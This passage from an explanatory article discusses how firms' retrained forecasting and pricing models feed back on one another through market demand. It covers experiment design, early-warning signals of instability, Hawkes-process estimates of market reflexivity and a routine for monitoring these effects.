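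Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, fitted their model to published estimates for Airbnb in large American cities and found that every market was susceptible to such reversals. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) tested Airbnb fees directly and found that interference between listings could account for at least 32.6% of an estimated effect.

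Johari and colleagues correct the bias by splitting listings equally, so that each group's prices affect the other group to the same extent. In the example, the platform can estimate the effect of a general increase by adding the two groups' changes from the original 600. One fell by 50 and the other rose by 80, so the estimated gain is 30, close to the true 38. The two figures would agree for a very small price change. Retraining adds another problem, because if a firm trains one model on data from both groups, the treatment affects the untreated group through the model. Johari and colleagues cite a study of recommendation algorithms in which sharing data this way could also reverse the apparent effect.

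A firm can also test very small changes on individuals and use a model to calculate the market-wide effect. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) developed this approach for payments to suppliers, such as ride-hailing drivers. The platform randomly pays each driver slightly more or less than usual. These changes cancel out across thousands of drivers, so they barely disturb the market.

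Suppose drivers work in proportion to what they expect to earn, and the number of rides is fixed. One driver who gets 1% more per ride works 1% more. If all drivers get 1% more, they add hours but share the same rides, so total hours rise by only about 0.5%. Wager and Xu's method can convert the first figure into the second because drivers affect one another only through total supply. A ride-hailing company knows how many of its own drivers are working, but total supply also includes its rivals' drivers.

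A company can instead apply a change to a whole region, so that treated and untreated customers rarely interact. This makes the sample much smaller. In Wager and Xu's example, a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries would have only 100 units to compare. Switchback experiments avoid this by switching the whole market back and forth between two versions.

Regional variation can also show how errors build up as a firm retrains. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests charging slightly different prices in different local markets to estimate how strongly one model affects the next. The paper's formulas then give confidence intervals for the retrained models. When the model is a single number and each round multiplies errors by s, sampling errors from earlier rounds raise the eventual standard error by a factor of 1/√(1 − s²). This factor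 is 1.25 when s is −0.6 and 2.3 when s is 0.9. The theory covers only a single firm whose retraining converges.

### When the rival retrains during the test

The methods above correct for spillovers between a firm's own customers, but a rival's model can also change during the test. In the market where two firms forecast one demand figure, z = 10 − 0.6(w1 + w2), the first firm stops retraining and waits for its rival's forecast to stop changing. It then raises its own forecast by one unit and keeps it there.

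Demand falls by 0.6 in the first week. The rival refits to that lower demand and cuts its own forecast by 0.6, which raises demand by 0.36. Demand is then only 0.24 below its old level, so the rival raises its forecast again. Once the rival has settled, its forecast has changed by the same amount as demand. If that amount is x, then

x = −0.6 − 0.6x, so x = −0.6/1.6 = −0.375

If both firms retrain, the multiplier is −1.2 and their forecasts swing ever more widely. But a firm that measured only the first week would estimate its effect at −0.6, and one that waited longer would estimate it at −0.375. Both figures are below one in size, so the firm's retraining would look safe, and the longer measurement would make it look safer.

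The gap between the two measurements reveals the rival's influence, R. The long-run effect is the short-run effect divided by 1 − R, so

R = 1 − (−0.6)/(−0.375) = −0.6

Adding the firm's own −0.6 gives the multiplier of −1.2. If each firm had positive feedback of 0.6, the rival would amplify the change instead of partly undoing it, increasing the effect from 0.6 to 1.5.

This calculation assumes that both firms forecast the same figure. Suppose instead that each has its own customers, with

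z1 = 10 − 0.6w1 + 0.45w2  
z2 = 10 + 0.5w1

The first firm would again measure −0.6 at first and −0.375 in the long run, but this market settles when both firms retrain. The difference appears in the weeks between:

| Change in the first firm's demand | Shared demand | Separate customers |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Week 2 | −0.24 | −0.375 |
| Week 3 | −0.456 | −0.375 |
| Week 4 | −0.326 | −0.375 |
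| Long run | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Growth factor if both firms retrain | −1.2 | −0.86 |

With one rival and straight-line responses, three weeks of perfect data would be enough to calculate the growth factor. Let d1 be the change in demand in the first week, and d2 and d3 the further changes in the second and third. In the shared market these are −0.6, 0.36 and −0.216. The ratio d3/d2, here −0.6, shows how strongly the rival's forecast affects its own next forecast. The possible growth factors λ then solve

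λ² − (d1 + d3/d2)λ + d1(d3/d2) − d2 = 0

The solutions are 0 and −1.2. In the market with separate customers they are 0.26 and −0.86. The firm doesn't need its rival's data to find these values, because the rival's reaction shows up in the firm's own demand.

Real data are noisy, though. Suppose unrelated events typically move weekly demand by one unit, or 100 requests. To distinguish −0.6 from −0.375 at 5% significance with an 80% chance of success, the firm would need about 310 readings of each. Changing its forecast by 5 units instead of one would reduce that to about 12 of each, but it would also make the firm's forecasts much less accurate and might provoke an unusual response from the rival.

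The measured difference in demand also depends on the timing of the changes. If the firm chooses between a high and a low forecast at random each week, the difference averages −0.6, because each choice is independent of what the rival saw the week before. If the firm holds each forecast for many weeks, the difference is about −0.375. If it strictly alternates, the difference is −1.5. Each high-forecast week then follows a low-forecast week, when demand was high, so the rival raises its forecast in the same weeks as the firm.

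Comparing cities can hide the rival's reaction completely. Suppose the firm raises its forecast in half of its cities, and the rival fits a single model to data from all of them. The rival's forecast then changes by the same amount in every city, so the difference between the two groups stays at −0.6 however long the test lasts. The firm would wrongly conclude that its rival had not responded.

A rival's own experiments only add noise if their timing is unrelated to the firm's. But if both firms test on the same holidays, each would measure −1.2 instead of −0.6, the same kind of error that correlated price tests produce. Choosing test dates at random prevents this, unless the rival can react within the test period. German gas stations with pricing software, for example, could match a competitor's price too quickly for a daily test to isolate the effect of one station's price.

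### Estimating rivals' influence

Even a clear difference between short-run and long-run effects doesn't prove that a rival reacted. Customers may respond strongly to a higher fare in the first week and then get used to it, which would produce the same partial recovery in demand. The rival's deployment dates would help tell these explanations apart. If the rival updates its model every Monday and demand recovers in steps on Mondays, its model is the more likely cause.

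The firm may also want to know how its rival's models affect demand when the rival acts first. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain why this is difficult to measure. Each entry in their reflexivity matrix describes how one firm would respond if another deployed a different model, but an event such as a concert may affect both firms at once. The matrix for a market of ten firms has 100 entries.

To measure a rival's influence, a firm needs something that changes the rival's model without affecting local demand in any other way. If the rival fits one model to data from several cities, a storm in Chicago might raise its forecasts in Boston. If its Boston forecast rises by 2 and demand there falls by 1.2, the rival's influence is −0.6, provided the storm doesn't also change how many people travel to Boston. The firm wouldn't see the rival's forecast, but it could often see the rival's fares and so at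 least estimate their influence. Such events are rare.

The firms could measure the feedback multiplier directly by all raising their forecasts by one unit in the same week. But where forecasts set fares, that would mean agreeing to raise fares together, which is price fixing. Competition law in the United States and the European Union also restricts rivals' exchange of commercially sensitive information such as planned prices. A firm has commercial reasons to keep its deployment dates and test prices secret too, since a competitor could exploit them.

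A regulator could collect the data from each firm without sharing it with competitors, and it wouldn't need the firms' models. If each firm varied its forecasts at random and reported the changes, their dates and the demand that followed, the regulator could estimate every firm's immediate influence on every other firm at the same time. Pooling the firms' ordinary records would be less useful, because their forecasts rise and fall together.

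Regulators can face long disputes over measurements of even one firm's influence. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services in its search results and favoring its own. Google argued, among other things, that the Commission's data analysis contained errors, and the European Court of Justice did not uphold the decision until 2024. An experiment on Bing during the investigation lasted a week because the altered results were noticeably worse for users.

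The browser extension avoided some of these difficulties because an outsider can rearrange search results on a volunteer's screen. Measuring the influence of a ride-hailing company's prices in this way would need the company's cooperation or a legal order, because the company sets the fares.

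## Warning signs in the data a firm already holds

Experiments reduce a firm's accuracy and revenue, so most firms will start with the forecast errors they already record. In the linear market, those errors seem to be enough to tell whether the market will settle. Each firm uses last week's demand as its forecast, so its error (demand minus forecast) is the change in demand since last week. Each error is therefore s times the one before, where s is the feedback multiplier. Starting from a forecast of 0, the errors are 10, −6 and 3.6 when s is −0.6, so the market settles, and 10, −12 and 14.4 when s is −1.2, so it doesn't. A firm could find s by dividing one error by the previous one, without knowing anything about its rivals.

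This works only if nothing except the forecasts moves demand.

### How noise and trends imitate feedback

Suppose that forecasts have no effect on demand, which varies at random around its ordinary level, and that a firm expects each Friday to be as busy as the last. After an unusually busy Friday, demand usually falls back toward normal, so a positive error tends to be followed by a negative one. The correlation between successive errors is −0.5. A firm that took this correlation for its feedback multiplier would conclude that it faced fairly strong negative feedback when there was none.

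If s is between −1 and 1 and the noise is independent from week to week, the correlation r between successive errors is

r = −(1 − s)/2

When s is −0.6, r is −0.8, and when s is 0.6, r is −0.2, so errors tend to alternate even under positive feedback. The firm can correct for the noise by calculating 1 + 2r, which equals s. If all firms damp their retraining by the same amount, 1 + 2r is instead the factor by which each round multiplies the distance from the stable point.

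As s approaches 1, r approaches zero, so a firm close to a runaway would see errors with no pattern. Forecasters usually take such errors as the sign of a good model.

The correction fails if outside demand is persistent. Suppose forecasts again have no effect, but demand each week keeps 60% of last week's departure from normal, perhaps because spells of bad weather last. Successive errors then have a correlation of −0.2, and the firm's log follows the same statistical pattern as in a market with s = 0.6, so more weeks of ordinary data would not distinguish the two. Growth in outside demand can even look like a runaway market. If a new district's demand rises by 20% a week, from 10 to 12, 14.4 and 17.28, the errors are 2, 2.4 and 2.88, each 1.2 times the last.

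Freezing its forecast would help a firm tell whether feedback or the weather is causing the correlation between successive weeks' demand. If two firms each contribute 0.3 to a feedback multiplier of 0.6 and one stops updating its forecast, the correlation drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If the weather is responsible, the correlation stays at 0.6. The firm would need to freeze its forecast for about 60 weeks to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6 reliably. It could tell sooner by making large random changes to the forecast instead.

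### Slow recovery from shocks

A system close to losing stability recovers slowly from disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes two common signs of it, a rise in variance and a rise in lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value in a series and the one before. The linear market shows why both should change. The figures below assume full retraining and independent outside noise with a variance of 1.

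| s | Lag-one autocorrelation of demand | Variance of demand | Rounds until a shock shrinks to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 | 230 |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | 5.3 | 22 |

Under negative feedback, the autocorrelation falls toward −1 as the market nears instability. A monitor that detects only rising autocorrelation would therefore miss the growing swings in the two-firm market, so a firm should track the autocorrelation's absolute value instead.

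Tests on real markets have given mixed results. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, searched 115 years of daily Dow Jones index values for warning signs. Autocorrelation did not rise clearly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 or 2008. Variance did, but seven of the sixteen strong rises they found had no crisis near them. The successful warnings were little help in predicting timing, since one came three years before the 1929 crash.

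Guttal and colleagues conclude that the crashes probably came from increasingly strong shocks in markets that were not close to a tipping point. The linear market allows for this too, because doubling the size of outside shocks quadruples the variance of demand without changing s.

*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studies seven collapses in Bitcoin futures between 2022 and 2025. In each, the exchange forcibly closed positions that traders held with borrowed money, which moved the price closer to the level that would trigger more closures. The autocorrelation of prices rose before five of the collapses but gave no clear warning before the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs in February and October 2025. Variance rose before nearly every collapse, but it also often rises in ordinary periods.

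The measure that gave the warning also differed between events. Before the October 2025 collapse, the signal appeared in borrowing and order flow but hardly at all in the price, while in August 2024 it appeared mostly in the price. The only pattern common to all six collapses with suitable data was that the balance between aggressive buying and selling became less variable. Garcia Seuma compared this with 300 ordinary periods and found that it was unlikely to be chance overall, but two of the six cases looked no different from ordinary periods.

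Anyone who studies only collapses is also likely to mistake bad luck for approaching instability. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that a stable system can collapse after an unlucky run of shocks, and that the run raises variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse, which can look like a warning.

The absence of a warning signal does not mean the market is stable. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when a system has several variables, stable movements in some can hide the slowing in others. In the earlier market where the gap between two firms with separate demands grows every week, total demand never changes, so an engineer who watched only the total would miss the growing gap. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation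 fall before a switch.

All these signals appear only if a market approaches instability gradually, and some markets become unstable suddenly. In Piliouras and Yu's model, when forecasters have a learning rate of 0.05 and a total influence of 5, a small shock shrinks to less than a tenth of its size within two rounds. If a large firm with an influence of 9 then enters, the total becomes 14 and the forecasts turn chaotic. The earlier data contain no warning because total influence never passed through the levels between 5 and 14.

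If the influence had grown slowly, the forecasts would have recovered more and more slowly as the total neared 8.5, where they begin to alternate. That would have warned of the alternation but not of the chaos that comes later. Once the forecasts are alternating, their variance is already high, and the sign of the next loss of stability is a slower return to their cycle, which the usual indicators don't measure.

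A cutoff can also remove the warning. If outside demand rises gradually toward the level that triggers a surge fare, shocks still fade immediately until the week the swings start.

### How many price changes trigger others

Financial researchers have another way to measure feedback, based on the times at which prices change. A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which every event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The rate of events at time t is

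λ(t) = μ + the sum of h(t − tᵢ) over all earlier events tᵢ

Here μ is the background rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news, and h describes how the influence of an earlier event fades. The area under h is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of events that each event directly triggers. If n is 0.8, one outside event leads on average to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5 events, counting itself. Four of the five are triggered by earlier events, so n is also the share of all events that are triggered, provided n is constant and below 1. At n = 1 the sum grows without limit, and researchers call the market critical.

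In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) applied this model to about 24 million price changes in E-mini futures between 1998 and 2010, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to 0.7–0.8 after 2007, which they attributed to the growth of algorithmic trading. During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. It did not change unusually on April 27, 2010, when prices fell after downgrades of Greek and Portuguese debt.

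They suggest that n could warn of flash crashes, because it was already above its 95th percentile at about 2:30 p.m., before the jump in trading. But one reading in twenty is that high by definition, so someone who took a reading every five minutes would see about four such readings on an ordinary trading day.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed the rise. They fitted a model in which influence fades much more slowly to two-month periods of data, and found n close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. To explain the difference, they simulated markets in which n was always 1 but reactions got faster over time. Filimonov and Sornette's method, applied to these simulations, gave estimates of n that were well below 1 and rose steadily, because more of the reactions fell inside a 30-minute window as they sped up. Hardiman and colleagues agreed that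 short-term feedback had increased, and reserved judgment on the flash crash warning.

Filimonov and Sornette replied that the value near 1 was an error. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), they joined a simulated record with n = 0.5 to one with n = 0.3, and fitting the model to the combined record gave n = 0.8. In the model, events cluster only because some trigger others, so the difference between a busy period and a quiet one appears in the estimate as feedback. In another test, no event triggered any other, but the exchange released its records in one-second batches. Treating the times as accurate to a millisecond gave n = 0.86.

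Later studies that let the background rate vary mostly support a value of n below 1. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) strongly rejected n = 1 for the markets it examined. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that assuming a constant background rate can raise the estimate by as much as 0.3 over windows of several days. *The excess volatility puzzle explained by financial noise amplification from endogenous feedbacks* (Wehrli and Sornette, 2022) put n at about 0.8 for E-mini futures and 0.6 for the euro–dollar exchange rate. It also notes that recovery time in this model is proportional to 1/(1 − n), so a ratio near 1 should appear together with slow recovery.

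Sornette coauthored all these rejections, and the question is still disputed. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) finds that a fit can swap slow triggering for background activity with almost no loss of accuracy, so the data only weakly determine total triggering. The estimate also depends on how exchange prices reach the researcher. In *Event definition and the branching ratio*, Hyoeun Lee (2026) studied eight American stocks whose recorded prices combine quotes from many exchanges. Because the quotes arrive at slightly different times, one price move often appears as two changes less than a millisecond apart. Counting both tripled the estimated triggering within one second.

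An estimate just below 1 can also hide a brief runaway. In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) simulated records in which n was usually 0.65 but rose to 1.35 for a short episode. Fitting a model with a constant n typically gave 0.96, from which an investigator would have wrongly concluded that the market was always close to runaway. Sornette's alternative method is designed to detect such episodes. It rarely misclassifies a surge of outside events as one, but it can if the fading time chosen for h is wrong.

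A firm could learn little about retraining from even an accurate branching ratio. The ratio measures how well past events predict new ones, not whether they caused them. In these studies it also ignores direction, so a rise followed by a fall counts the same as two rises. The time it covers is also too short. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) estimates the ratio at about 0.80 for Chicago Mercantile Exchange data, with an influence that fades in about 167 millionths of a second. Firms that retrain weekly affect each other over weeks, and a fit with a flexible background rate would count such slow changes as coming from outside.

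### A monitoring routine

A firm can learn more from its own records if it plans what to log. For every model deployment, it should log the date, the training data, the forecasts and the resulting actions, such as the fares it set. It can't see its rivals' deployments, but it can log abrupt changes in how they set prices.

These dates let the firm compare errors just before and just after an update, but the comparison is misleading if the firm deploys a model as soon as it is fitted. If four busy weeks lead the firm to raise its forecast, demand will probably fall afterwards whether or not the new forecast has any effect. To reduce this problem, the firm could fit a model to weeks 1–4, deploy it at the start of week 9, and compare weeks 5–8 with weeks 9–12. If its forecast rose by 5 and average demand fell by 3, its own effect would be about −0.6 per unit of forecast, provided that its rival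 did not retrain in the meantime. With weekly noise of one unit, the firm could detect a fall of 3, but not the fall of 0.6 from a one-unit update. If outside demand is persistent, some of the false effect remains despite the delay, so the firm should also choose deployment dates at random.

To test whether a rival's model update affects its own predictions, a firm should keep its own model fixed and check whether that model's errors jump on the date of the update. Even if they do, the update may not be the cause, because the rival may have been responding to news that would have changed demand anyway.

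The size of each retraining step is also worth tracking. For a model with many parameters, the firm can measure the step by how much the forecasts change on a fixed set of inputs. Steps that grow and alternate in direction suggest negative feedback. Small steps don't rule out a runaway, because positive feedback makes each step smaller while letting the forecasts wander further. In the linear market with noise of variance 1, the variance of the steps is 2/(1 + s), which is 5 when s is −0.6, 2 with no feedback, and 1.05 when s is 0.9.

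A firm can detect this wandering by keeping a frozen reference model and measuring how far its current forecasts move from the reference over many updates. Running the reference in the background takes almost no extra computing, but it shows only that the data have changed. If the firm also uses the reference to set fares in a few randomly chosen districts, it can see how its recent updates have affected demand, as long as riders and drivers rarely cross between districts.

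Finally, the firm can test its old models on new data. In the two-firm market with s = −1.2, demand in the fourth week is −4.88. The deployed model forecasts 12.4 and misses by 17.3, while its three predecessors would have missed by 4.9, 14.9 and 2.9. In each week from the second to the fourth, the deployed model does worse than every model it replaced. If steady outside growth were driving demand instead, the newest model would do best. But this test can't show how an old model would perform if the firm brought it back, because using it would change demand.

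| Pattern | Explanations other than feedback | Experiment to separate them | Response if feedback is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors alternate and grow | A new two-week cycle in demand, such as paydays | Freeze the model for several weeks and see whether the swings shrink | Slower updates |
| Errors alternate without growing | A model that copies noise | Train on a longer history, then test fares just above and below any cutoff | Slower updates, and fares that rise gradually |
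| Errors keep the same sign and grow | Outside growth | Raise and lower the forecast at random | A fixed reference or a cap on forecasts |
| Shocks take longer to fade | Outside disturbances that last longer | Change the forecast by a known amount every few months and time the recovery | Slower updates if demand overshoots, otherwise a fixed reference |
| Errors jump when a rival updates | News that affected both firms | Hold the model fixed through several updates that events in other cities prompted | Slower updates, and a report to a supervisor if the swings continue |
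| All models fail at once, including the frozen one | A sudden outside shock or a faulty data feed | Check the feed against another source, and compare districts with and without automated fares | A pause, and a report if other firms may be affected |

The firm can try slower updates before the experiment is finished, because they do little harm if the alarm was false. If demand is really growing by one unit a week, moving the forecast only halfway to the new data raises the firm's usual error from 1 to 2. Correcting a runaway instead requires a fixed reference, which usually leaves a permanent error, so the firm should have evidence from a randomized test before using one.

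A pause means returning to manual decisions or a simple fixed rule. If losses are mounting quickly, the firm can justify a pause without knowing the cause, but pausing removes only that firm's part of the feedback. If the swings continue, the firm should report them to a supervisor, which could collect every firm's deployment dates and check whether they coincide with the swings.

Mahrous and Di Pietro leave to future work whether estimated feedback strengths predict instability in real markets, so each firm has to choose its own thresholds. A firm that runs five checks every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about 13 false alarms a year.
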